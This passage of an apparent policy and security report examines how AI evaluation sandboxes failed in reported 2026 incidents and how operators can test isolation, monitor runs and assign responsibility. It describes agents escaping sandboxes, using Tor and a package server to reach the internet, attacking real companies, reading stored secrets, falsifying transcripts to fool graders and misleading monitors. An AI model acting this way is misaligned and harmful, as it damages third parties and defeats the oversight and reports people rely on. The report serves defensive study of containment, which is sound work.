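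The model interface is the part of an isolation test that engineers are most likely to leave out, because the connection does not start in the sandbox. Some model providers offer web search and code execution on their own machines. METR warns that a sandbox's network rules do not govern these tools and advises treating them as network access. An agent could send information out in a search query and read the results, even if every connection from its container were closed.

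The conclusion about the package server is narrower than the others because OpenAI's rebuilt server passed a similar test two days before agents got through it. The operators in this example would have to close three routes and then repeat every test in the table, because fixing one setting can change another.

### Having the model attack the sandbox

A model can find some of the requests that testers did not think of. Since August 2026, Anthropic has asked partners who test its less restricted models to have the model under test look for weaknesses in its own sandbox before the evaluation starts. The model first reads the configuration and reports any problems. It then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the sandbox has no internet access, and ideally the test takes place inside a second sandbox. Anthropic wants this testing to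 be extensive because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

There is good evidence that models can test a sandbox's isolation. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, in which a model inside a container tries to break out into the surrounding virtual machine. The leading models reliably escaped from containers with common misconfigurations or exposed control interfaces, and sometimes exploited harder flaws in the container software and the kernel. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* announced the benchmark in March 2026, so the models it tested are older than those testers now have to contain.

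The benchmark measures models, and a low score would not show that anyone's sandbox is strong. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the benchmark's designers deliberately planted known kinds of weakness. For operators, the result is mainly a warning about what happens if a review misses a wrong setting. The survey also describes SandboxEval, which comes closer to testing the sandbox itself. It runs untrusted code in an open-source evaluation framework and checks for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access.

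*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues that a test environment has to be more secure than the target inside it. If the target is a carefully checked cryptographic library and the sandbox is an average Linux system, escaping the container may be easier for the agent than finding a subtle flaw in the library. The paper concludes that operators must keep testing their sandboxes against the agents they want to contain. This supports Anthropic's choice to test the sandbox with the same model that will be evaluated in it, since an older model's failure to escape is weak evidence that a stronger one would fail too.

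Placing the sandbox inside a second one makes an escape attempt safer to test but can hide whether it succeeded. Suppose the inner sandbox has an open internet connection and the outer one blocks all traffic. When the model tries to load a web page, the request passes through the inner boundary, but the outer boundary stops it, so the model reports that it could not get out. Supervisors therefore need to record traffic between the two boundaries or place a simulated internet there for the model to find. They also need to copy each supporting service, such as a package server, into the outer sandbox, because the test cannot find flaws in a service it leaves out.

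Supervisors shouldn't rely on a model's own report of whether it has escaped, because the model can be wrong. Models in the 2026 incidents misjudged which systems were real. METR notes that some gVisor interfaces look dangerously open but only imitate the kernel's and don't affect the host. METR advises judging an escape by whether the agent reached the host.

A failed attack shows only that one model did not find a way out in the time it had. A longer attempt or a new technique might succeed. Still, attacking the sandbox is the only step before a run that has much chance of finding a flaw that neither the operator nor the software's maker knows about.

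### Checking that the task can be solved

Anthropic also asks its partners to confirm, before a run, that each challenge can be solved in principle. AISI has adopted a slightly stricter check, which requires tasks to be correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. The difference matters for isolation because a task that an agent can solve only by leaving the exercise could pass Anthropic's check but not AISI's. In AISI's July tests, faulty prompts led some agents to believe they had been given such a task.

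The most convincing check is to carry out the designer's solution in the finished environment, starting from the agent's container and using only what the prompt provides. This would have caught the target container that failed to start in OpenAI's o1 test. It would also have revealed a prompt written for a different range. The tester should also leave the environment running for as long as the longest permitted run, to check that the target doesn't shut down early, and confirm that the command for giving up works.

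Some benchmarks make this difficult. Somebody would have to produce a solution to each ExploitGym task that no model has solved, and each solution may take an expert days. To avoid this work, a tester could leave those tasks out and lose some information about the strongest models, or run them only in a sandbox with no supporting services that connect to anything outside it.

A successful solution run also serves as a positive control for the network probes, because it shows that the agent's machine can contact the target.

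### What a series of clean tests proves

If a team launches 300 sandboxes, probes each one and finds no open connection, the fault rate could still be one launch in a hundred.

The arithmetic is short. Let *p* be the unknown share of launches with an open connection, and assume that the launches are independent and that the probe would detect the fault. The chance that all *n* launches test clean is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

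(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 300 clean launches, the bound is 1%. If the true share were 1%, the team would still see 300 clean launches about 4.9% of the time.

| Clean launches | Upper bound on the share that are open | Open sandboxes this allows in 10,000 runs |
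|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

These are upper bounds, and the true number may well be zero. But when an evaluation is large, a modest series of tests can't rule out a large number of runs with open connections. Anthropic's first search of its old transcripts covered 141,006 runs. If 1% of those had started with an open connection, agents could have used it in about 1,400 runs.

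The tests are usually not independent, because operators start sandboxes from a template, a stored set of files and settings copied for each one. If the template has a wrong firewall rule, all 300 copies have it. If the tester's probe cannot detect that rule, for example because it tries only IPv4, it will miss the fault 300 times. The team has then effectively repeated one test, and the 1% figure does not account for errors in the template.

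Suppose the 300 launches came from five templates. For faults in the templates, the sample size is five, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45%. If the team uses only those five, it can examine each one thoroughly and does not need an estimate. In an hour, trying 60 different routes out of one running copy will reveal more about a shared fault than loading the same web page from 60 copies. Irregular's open connection appears to have been a shared fault.

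Repeated launches are still useful for finding faults that vary from one copy to the next. A firewall might occasionally finish loading after the agent has started work, or a sandbox might start on a machine that lacks the privileges for isolation and, like GitLab's, run without it. To catch such faults, engineers can have the harness run a few quick probes in every new sandbox and block the agent from starting if any result is unexpected. At ten seconds per sandbox, probing 10,000 sandboxes would take about 28 hours of machine time, less than the longest single run in Anthropic's four incidents. The team would then no longer have to estimate the share of faulty launches from a sample. The probes would still miss a connection that opens partway through a run, which only live monitoring could catch.

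### Repeating the test, and the payment-card precedent

The payment-card industry has required regular tests of isolation for years. Its rules are in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). A shop or bank can reduce the number of systems the rules cover by separating those that handle card data from the rest of its network, which the standard calls segmentation, but it must then prove that the separation works.

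The tests are penetration tests, in which a tester tries to break through the isolation. WithPCI's *11.4.5 If segmentation is used to isolate the CDE from other networks* reproduces the main requirement, under which companies must test at least once every 12 months and after any change to the controls. The test must cover every control in use and confirm that the card systems are isolated from all systems outside the standard's scope. Service providers, which handle card data on behalf of others, must test at least once every six months. The tester must be qualified and organisationally independent, and the provider must keep the results for its assessors, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025).

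Much of this carries over to AI sandboxes. The standard requires testers to attack the separation itself, so a correct diagram or policy is not enough. It also requires a new test after a change and on a set date. The set date matters because staff may not recognise a change as relevant.

The intervals, however, are far too long for AI evaluations. Agents used Irregular's open connection between January and July 2026, and a six-monthly test held just before it opened might not have led to its discovery much sooner. AI sandboxes also last for hours rather than years, and a new model may be able to break a boundary that held against the previous one. A more capable model should therefore count as a change, even if the network is the same.

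Another difference is that PCI DSS mainly addresses attackers who try to get into a protected area from outside, while in an AI evaluation the attacker starts inside, with a working computer and instructions to break into things. A test that starts from outside the sandbox therefore doesn't show whether the attacker can get out.

AWS's *What is Reachability Analyzer?* suggests running its path check automatically whenever the network's configuration changes. This is quick and inexpensive, but it misses anything the tool can't detect, so a live probe should follow.

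### Current practice among developers and testers

Anthropic's requirements are the most specific that AI companies published in 2026. By default, a partner's sandbox may connect only to the model's API, the API keys must be stored outside the sandbox, and the partner should verify this configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic adopted the same practices internally. It had used its models to look for weaknesses in its training and evaluation sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview, but it admits that this work did not cover evaluations run by third parties.

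Anthropic's post does not specify which connections a partner must try, from which machines, or what record it must keep. A partner could try to load one web page from the agent's container, see the request fail, and believe it had verified the configuration. Verifying only before each evaluation also leaves later launches unchecked if the evaluation consists of thousands of separate launches over several days.

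OpenAI has put more emphasis on continuous testing. It is developing tools that use its own models to check the security of its research environments regularly, covering individual programs, supporting services and infrastructure configuration. It is also adding automated probers, which repeatedly test whether the controls work. Existing security teams carried out the first assessments, and the company wants to move towards having models run attacks continuously with less human direction.

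Continuous testing suits a large shared environment, where many teams make changes and no single evaluation provides an obvious time to check. But an evaluation can still start in a faulty sandbox. A prober that runs every hour might not find an open connection until almost an hour after an agent does. For high-risk runs, OpenAI would need regular probes and a rule that no run starts until the latest probe finds no faults.

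METR states in its documentation that its platform, Hawk, does not yet automatically probe the sandbox or validate the configuration before a cybersecurity evaluation, which leaves the user to read the rules. METR also recommends launching one small run first, but a small run mostly reveals missing access and can look normal even if the user permitted too much.

### The cost of testing and the risk of false assurance

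Most of these steps take little time compared with the evaluations they protect. An engineer can write the worked table's probes in a day and reuse them for every template, and running them automatically takes minutes.

The supervised attack requires far more resources, because it needs the new model, a second sandbox and people to watch it. The partner may receive the model only two or three days before the results are due, so time spent attacking the sandbox reduces the time left for the evaluation. Partners could reduce this conflict by testing each template in advance with the strongest model they already have, then making a shorter attempt with the new model. If there still isn't enough time, the developer has to extend the deadline or accept a smaller evaluation. Skipping the test would put the risk on outsiders, who gain nothing from meeting the deadline.

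Testing can also make people too confident. A manager who sees a table full of "closed" verdicts may approve an exception or drop another safeguard when the result does not justify it. A fixed set of probes also loses value as engineers learn to satisfy it and new routes appear outside it. The record should therefore state which connections the tester tried, from which machines, on what date and with which version of the template. After an incident anywhere in the industry, operators can add the agent's route to their own list of probes.

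Operators can check the test procedure by planting a fault. One engineer opens a single connection in a copy of the template and gives the copy to the testers without telling them which connection is open. The copy must run inside a second sandbox so that the planted fault cannot expose anyone. If the testers report that the copy is isolated, their earlier clean results deserve much less trust.

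## How open boundaries were discovered

Tests before a run will miss some open connections, so operators also need to notice when an agent uses one. In 2026, operators took between three days and about seven months to find out. Most of the organisations involved learned what their agents had done only after another organisation discovered an intrusion and reported it.

| Where the agents ran | First known outside activity | How the operator found out | Delay |
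|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber ranges | July 25 | A security alert on July 28 | Three days |
| OpenAI's research sandboxes | May 26, and again on July 8 | An alert on July 19, then a comparison of evidence with Hugging Face on July 20 | 12 days from July 8, or 55 from May 26 |
| Irregular's tests of Claude | January | Anthropic's searches of old transcripts in July and August | About seven months for the earliest incident |
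| Irregular's tests of Gemini | May | A warning from Irregular at the end of July | At least two months |
| Irregular's tests of Muse Spark | Early July | Unpublished | At most about a month |
| Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models | Unpublished | A warning from Irregular on July 29 | Unknown |

Outside AISI, each discovery led to the next, starting with one by a victim, Hugging Face. It detected the intrusion, cut off access two days after the agents had reached its internal systems, and disclosed the incident on July 16. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. That announcement prompted Anthropic to start searching its own transcripts on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, found three incidents the next day, and told Irregular on July 27. Irregular warned OpenAI two days later. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or not disclosed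 it, agents might have gone on using Irregular's open connection for much longer.

Few victims are as alert as Hugging Face. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed Claude in their systems, so testers cannot assume that a victim will complain.

### The Tor alert at AISI

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. An agent was using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code it had submitted to a real project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models.

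The response was fast, but the detection depended partly on luck. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so a connection to GitHub would have looked normal. Tor stood out because a test machine rarely has a reason to use it. An agent that attacked the same people without Tor might have continued until somebody read its transcript. AISI acknowledges that its general security monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked it sooner. Somebody on GitHub publicly challenged the agent's code during the run, so an outsider probably became suspicious before AISI did.

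### Early warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had its first warning in May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some instances of forbidden internet access. This was around the time agents first reached the internet through the package server.

On June 27, a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries connections across a network to find machines that respond. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The monitoring had worked, but the on-call staff mistakenly advised that the run did not have to stop.

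The next alert, on July 5, led OpenAI to rebuild the package server, and the evaluations resumed two days later. OpenAI describes no further alert until July 19, although agents were on the internet from July 8 and inside Hugging Face from July 11. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

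At 12:03 UTC on July 19, the security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read the 956 stored secrets, took control of the underlying machine and created another administrator account. AISI had needed only an hour, but its alert was easier to interpret because it showed data leaving through Tor, which is clearly suspicious. OpenAI's alert concerned account activity inside its own network.

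OpenAI linked the incident to Hugging Face on July 20, after its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the intrusion, and its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Each company had part of the evidence, and they had to compare it to be confident they were investigating the same incident.

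OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have changed the outcome on June 27, because responders knew the alert was genuine.

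An hour can still be too long, because agents shared Hugging Face's production credentials within half an hour of obtaining them. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

### Anthropic's three searches

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The company found three incidents, comprising six runs. It relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts so that it could disclose the incidents quickly.

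In August, while gathering transcripts for METR's investigation, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed. The runs in this set had also had internet access, and they included the January incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 could not end its run. This was the earliest of the four incidents, so Anthropic's first account, written in July, was wrong to date the earliest ones to April.

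The first search could succeed only if Anthropic knew which runs might have been connected, but a mistaken belief about this had caused the incidents. A search that skips every sandbox its operator believes to be sealed will miss any that are actually open. Operators could avoid this by recording the results of network probes with each run, so that after an incident they could identify the connected runs without relying on anyone's memory or a description of the environment.

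Anthropic's third search relied much less on such knowledge. It covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to security. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, regardless of how the sandbox was supposed to be configured. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9% of the total, that the first stage had flagged. People could not have done this review, which would have taken one person more than 380 working years at five minutes per transcript.

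Anthropic reported that the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is good evidence that its models had not caused many more intrusions as serious as these, but it does not rule out milder ones. Finding four known cases is also a fairly easy test, because a search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The first stage could also miss a connection that left no address in the transcript, such as one that a program made in the background without printing anything.

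### Why a sample would probably miss the attacks

Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the runs ended. The first search found intrusions in about one in 23,500 runs, so a sample would probably have missed them.

If reviewers read a random share *f* of the transcripts, they miss any particular run with probability 1 − *f*, so their chance of reading at least one of the six runs is about 1 − (1 − *f*)⁶. They are much less likely to find all three incidents, because two of them consisted of a single run each.

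| Share of transcripts read | Number read | Chance of including at least one of the six runs | Chance of including all three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1,400 | 6% | Less than 0.001% |
| 10% | About 14,100 | 47% | 0.3% |
| 39% | About 55,000 | 95% | 13% |
| 90% | About 126,900 | Over 99.9% | 81% |

These figures assume that a reviewer recognises every intrusion, so the real chances would be lower. A reviewer who reads quickly might mistake an attack on a real company for part of the exercise, as the models often did.

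A sample would be much more useful if reviewers looked for open connections instead of attacks. Suppose one run in 200 successfully connected to an outside system, usually harmlessly. A 1% sample would then include about seven such runs, and the chance of including none would be less than one in a thousand. Loading a single harmless web page is enough to show that a supposedly sealed environment is open, but reviewers who search only for serious misconduct would ignore it.

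### Searches by AISI and METR

AISI also scanned about 40,000 transcripts from its older evaluations, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

METR (2026) wrote on August 31 that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update soon. METR's publication list, *Updates*, includes no such report up to November 5. In the August statement, METR did not say how many runs it scanned or how it chose them. Anthropic's first search had also seemed complete until somebody assembled the files for another purpose, so METR's result is best treated as provisional.

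METR's own experience also shows how easily an organisation that runs evaluations can miss abnormal activity. In March 2026, an outside attacker stole one of its keys for public AI models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to recognise the theft partly because its evaluations normally use huge amounts of computing and produce many strange errors. No agent under test was involved, but an agent's unauthorised traffic could go unnoticed for the same reasons.

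### What logs, transcripts and live monitors reveal

A network log records which machine contacted which address, when, and how much data passed between them. If the operator collects the log outside the sandbox, the agent cannot easily alter it, and nothing the agent writes in its reasoning affects it. Logs work best when the rules on network access are strict. Agents in Irregular's environment should have had no internet access, so an automatic alert on any connection to an outside address could have exposed the fault the first time an agent used it.

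A log is less informative when operators permit some outside traffic. It may show that an agent contacted GitHub but not what the agent did there, because the contents are normally encrypted. It may also not show the final destination of indirect traffic. A log at the boundary of OpenAI's sandboxes would have shown the agents' permitted requests to the package server, but staff would also have needed a record of the server's outgoing traffic to see where those requests ended up.

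A transcript is better evidence of what an agent was trying to do, because it contains the agent's reasoning, its commands and their results. But there is far too much text for people to read. In an earlier study, UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts and found that many were the equivalent of dozens of pages long. At 30 pages each, Anthropic's 141,006 transcripts would fill more than four million pages.

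Evaluators use AI models as reviewers. CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, gives its reviewers a list of known ways to cheat on a benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to ignore, and a general category for anything else. An operator could write a similar list for containment, with signs such as public addresses, new online accounts and credentials from outside the exercise. The operator also has to check that the reviewer finds known cases. NIST, which includes CAISI, describes a process in which evaluators repeatedly design, test and improve a scanner.

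Agents at OpenAI also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts to fool the scoring program. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. One technique made an agent appear to run one command while it ran another. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Those logs could still have misled anyone who relied on them if they correctly recorded the command the agent appeared to run. A separate record of network traffic would help expose such a substitution.

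A live monitor can stop an action before it takes effect, whereas reading logs or transcripts after a run can only limit further harm. According to Anthropic, its new classifier checks for aggressive probing of a sandbox, attempts to escape and unexpected internet access. If it detects any of these, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asks its evaluation partners to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously, using a monitor that has been given the scope of the exercise.

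A live monitor must allow or block each action before anyone knows the result, and its mistakes interrupt legitimate work. In an evaluation of 10,000 runs with 1,000 actions each, a monitor that wrongly blocks one harmless action in 10,000 would do so about 1,000 times. If each block ended the task, it could end almost a tenth of the runs early. Monitors for attack exercises therefore need narrow rules, since a rule against anything that looks like hacking would stop every run.

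If a model loses reward during training whenever a monitor catches it, it may learn to avoid detection instead of learning to stay inside the sandbox. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses during training to reduce this incentive.

OpenAI is adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program should touch. For example, any attempt to use a false password left in a sandbox would be a clear warning. The duplicate network address that the researchers at Davis used in the 1990s served a similar purpose.

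### Tests of the monitors on the recorded attacks

Anthropic tested several monitors on the transcripts of its first three incidents and reports that its new live monitors catch these behaviours reliably. But it built those monitors after the incidents, with this kind of failure in mind, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch an agent using an unfamiliar method.

The other monitors had different purposes. The cyber classifiers protect Anthropic's public models against misuse. Auto mode, a feature of Claude Code, checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones. The offline monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review finished runs for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour.

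| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Flagged more than 40% of turns | Flagged more than 40% of turns | Flagged more than 40% of turns |
| Auto mode | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% of actions | Denied 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident after the model wrote about the harm |

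The cyber classifiers would have ended all three sessions, since a single flagged turn ends a session. But they also flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet, and the instructions for the exercise were enough to trigger them. The classifiers detect hacking, which the test requires, and cannot distinguish targets inside the exercise from those outside it. Anthropic therefore does not use them in cyber evaluations.

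Auto mode would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, which generally gave up its attack on the real company after a refusal. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action after a refusal, which auto mode often blocked too. The internal research model rarely continued its attack after a refusal, but auto mode refused so few of its actions that it might not have prevented the harm. Anthropic suggests that this run looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag task, which auto mode is instructed not to block.

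The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's references to a simulation misled it until Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript. But if the reasoning were removed from every transcript, the monitor could miss incidents like the one involving the internal research model, which it flagged only because the model's reasoning identified the harm. The actions and results alone did not trigger a flag, perhaps because they gave little indication that anybody had been harmed. It would be safer to review each transcript both with and without the reasoning, and alert a person if either review found a problem. This would cost more and produce more false alarms, but a persuasive excuse in the reasoning would no longer be enough to prevent an alert. Anthropic says it is making its offline monitoring more robust and has added another classifier for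 incidents of this kind.

Before the July incident, OpenAI monitored agents' reasoning mainly for its internal coding agents and not for research workloads. It says its current monitors, had they been running then, would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face's systems. That alert could have prevented the breach if staff had stopped the runs. But by the time of the breach, agents had been on the internet for more than three days and had taken over the application on Modal about two days earlier, so OpenAI's claim does not establish that an alert would have come before the first intrusion.

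These results also come from attacks the companies had already studied, whereas a real agent might behave in ways nobody has anticipated. In October 2026, METR reported that independent testing of OpenAI's internal monitoring system had found several new vulnerabilities. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks looking for them. Earlier that year, a METR employee had also spent three weeks testing parts of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities.

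## Who must verify isolation

In Irregular's tests of Claude, Anthropic supplied the model and told it that it had no internet access, but the machines Irregular supplied were connected to the internet. Neither company noticed the contradiction for months.

### How each company can rely on the other

Judging whether a sandbox is strong enough requires knowing how capable the model is, which safeguards the developer has switched off, and how the evaluation partner built the network. The developer normally knows only the first two, and the partner only the third. The developer may assume that the partner, as a specialist in security testing, has checked its own machines, while the partner may assume that a developer with a large security team would have asked for proof if it wanted any.

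A second checker can therefore make matters worse. Suppose that either company, if it alone were responsible, would leave one evaluation in 20 unchecked. If both were responsible and kept to that standard, only one in 400 would go unchecked, provided their lapses were unrelated. But if each relied on the other and checked only half, one in four would go unchecked.

Companies that share a supplier might also rely on one another to check isolation. Irregular says that several leading AI developers use its evaluation platform, so each could assume that another had already found any fault as basic as an open connection.

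The partner is best placed to run the isolation test because it controls the machines and knows what else they connect to. Nothing can start until the developer provides the model, so the developer is the party best able to insist on the test. A sensible contract would require the partner to send dated results and the developer to withhold the model until someone on its staff has read them. The developer could also have its harness run a few probes through the agent's own tools, which would take minutes and would not depend on the partner's word.

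*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news analysis, proposes a simpler rule: "Whoever removes known safety measures owns what happens next." The rule works for OpenAI's own sandboxes, where one company made every decision. It is harder to apply to Irregular's tests, because the developers switched off the classifiers, the partner left the network open, and each may have been relying on the safeguard the other removed.

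Contracts can settle some of this in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), a cyber security agency, advises organisations that buy AI products to put security requirements in their contracts and specify which responsibilities they share with the supplier. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies also check whether their agreements with model providers, evaluation vendors and sandbox platforms entitle them to be notified when an incident in a vendor's environment reaches their own systems. The firm notes that the party whose agent caused the harm may hold the main record of what happened, and may not look at it until something else prompts a search.

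Such clauses protect only companies that have a contract with someone involved. If an agent attacks a small website because of the site's name, the owner may have no contract with the developer or the tester, and so no contractual right to a warning.

### New conditions for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the July disclosures. It has since asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices that include using a closed sandbox, checking the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation and monitoring evaluations live. The practices apply in full wherever a partner uses its own harness, sandbox or agents. By the end of August, outside evaluations had resumed under these conditions.

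The conditions require the partner to check isolation, but Anthropic's role is less clear. The published conditions do not require a partner to submit its results, and they name no penalty for skipping the check. Anthropic might therefore be unable to tell a partner that signed and did nothing from one that tested thoroughly, at least until an agent escaped.

Anthropic takes a more active role when a test needs internet access. It plans to work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run in which the model acts outside its scope. In August, it was still developing rules for partners with access to Claude Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards for them too.

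OpenAI announced a broader review on August 4 but gave less detail. It said it would examine how it identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees on their scope, and sets expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a run. It also promised clearer procedures for reporting incidents, and meetings with national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers. It did not commit to publishing the outcome, and outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether OpenAI now asks its partners for test results.

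Irregular's white paper was meant to guide the whole industry, and OpenAI planned to take part in it. It still had no publication date in early November, according to EconoTimes, so testers who resumed work before then did so without it.

People in the field disagree about how much new guidance they need. Mittelsteadt, the security expert who spoke of "basic control measures", considers keeping a test offline elementary. Fredrikson of Gray Swan, whose company tests models before release, told Semafor that "you probably need new best practices" even after following all the existing ones. Each view fits a different incident. Irregular needed only to apply an existing practice, since an ordinary network test would have exposed at least some of its open routes. OpenAI's agents got through a package server by exploiting previously unknown flaws, and a checklist of familiar settings would have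 offered little protection against that.

### Outside investigators

An outside investigator can check a developer's account of an incident if the developer grants enough access. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews. Investigators with this access can look for records that nobody thought to give them, which matters because Anthropic's own first search missed a set of transcripts. By contrast, the researchers who studied the OpenAI incident worked from messages and transcripts that OpenAI had supplied.

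The arrangement still has limits. Access to Anthropic's systems does not by itself include access to Irregular's machines, where the mistake occurred. Anthropic also chose to invite METR, and another developer could decline to do so. METR depends on developers for early access to the models it evaluates, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them, although its staff have published criticism of companies that gave them access.

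An investigation also comes after the harm. It can establish whether anybody tested a sandbox, but it does not replace the test.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Two days earlier, Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

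In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had asked both companies for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Of these, external evaluation is the most relevant to how responsibility is split between developer and partner.

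By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc (2026) describes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The investigations could open that month or in January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. Officially, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had entered the systems of any organisation based in the EU.

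The main legal obstacle is an exemption for research. The companies could argue that testing an agent is part of research, so the Act does not apply until the model goes on sale. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing something on the market. He says experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers over an unreleased model.

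The Commission takes a broader view, telling Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run, the longest stage of training. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On this theory, the offence would be the developer's poor assessment, even if it had hired a partner to run the sandbox.

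The two readings may be compatible for some models. A duty that begins with pre-training must cover tests before release, at least for a model that the developer later sells. The duty is harder to apply to a model such as Anthropic's internal research model, which the company never intended to release. The exemption therefore looks weakest for ordinary pre-release evaluations and strongest for experimental models, even though these can do the same damage to someone else's server.

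An earlier case suggests that the Commission does not treat testing as exempt. Soares reports that OpenAI failed to submit a report required by the Act on an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Regulators would be unlikely to expect a report on a test that the law did not cover.

Even if the Act applies, the AI Office's strongest powers fit the problem badly. It can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market, but the fault may lie in a test network that no customer uses. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company could say it had shut one model down and moved to another. He suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they can demand, such as limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. He also suggested that they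 check whether companies are following the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents and to report cyber incidents.

A test record could also matter in court. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, Gori said, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. It is unclear whether a developer would only need to say that it never wanted the agent to get out, or would have to show what it had done to prevent this. If it had to show its precautions, dated results of tests run inside the sandbox would be much better evidence than a contract that described the sandbox as closed.

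### Two bills in the US Congress

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large developers to be able to shut down their models and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the attack on Hugging Face when they introduced it in July. Lieu's office said that incident reports and preserved records would let people "actually learn from failures".

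The bill would probably not have required a report on that attack. It covers only events that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is an organised attempt to find a system's weaknesses. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the bill's emergency powers either. The draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so its drafters may not have considered a test that escaped its sandbox.

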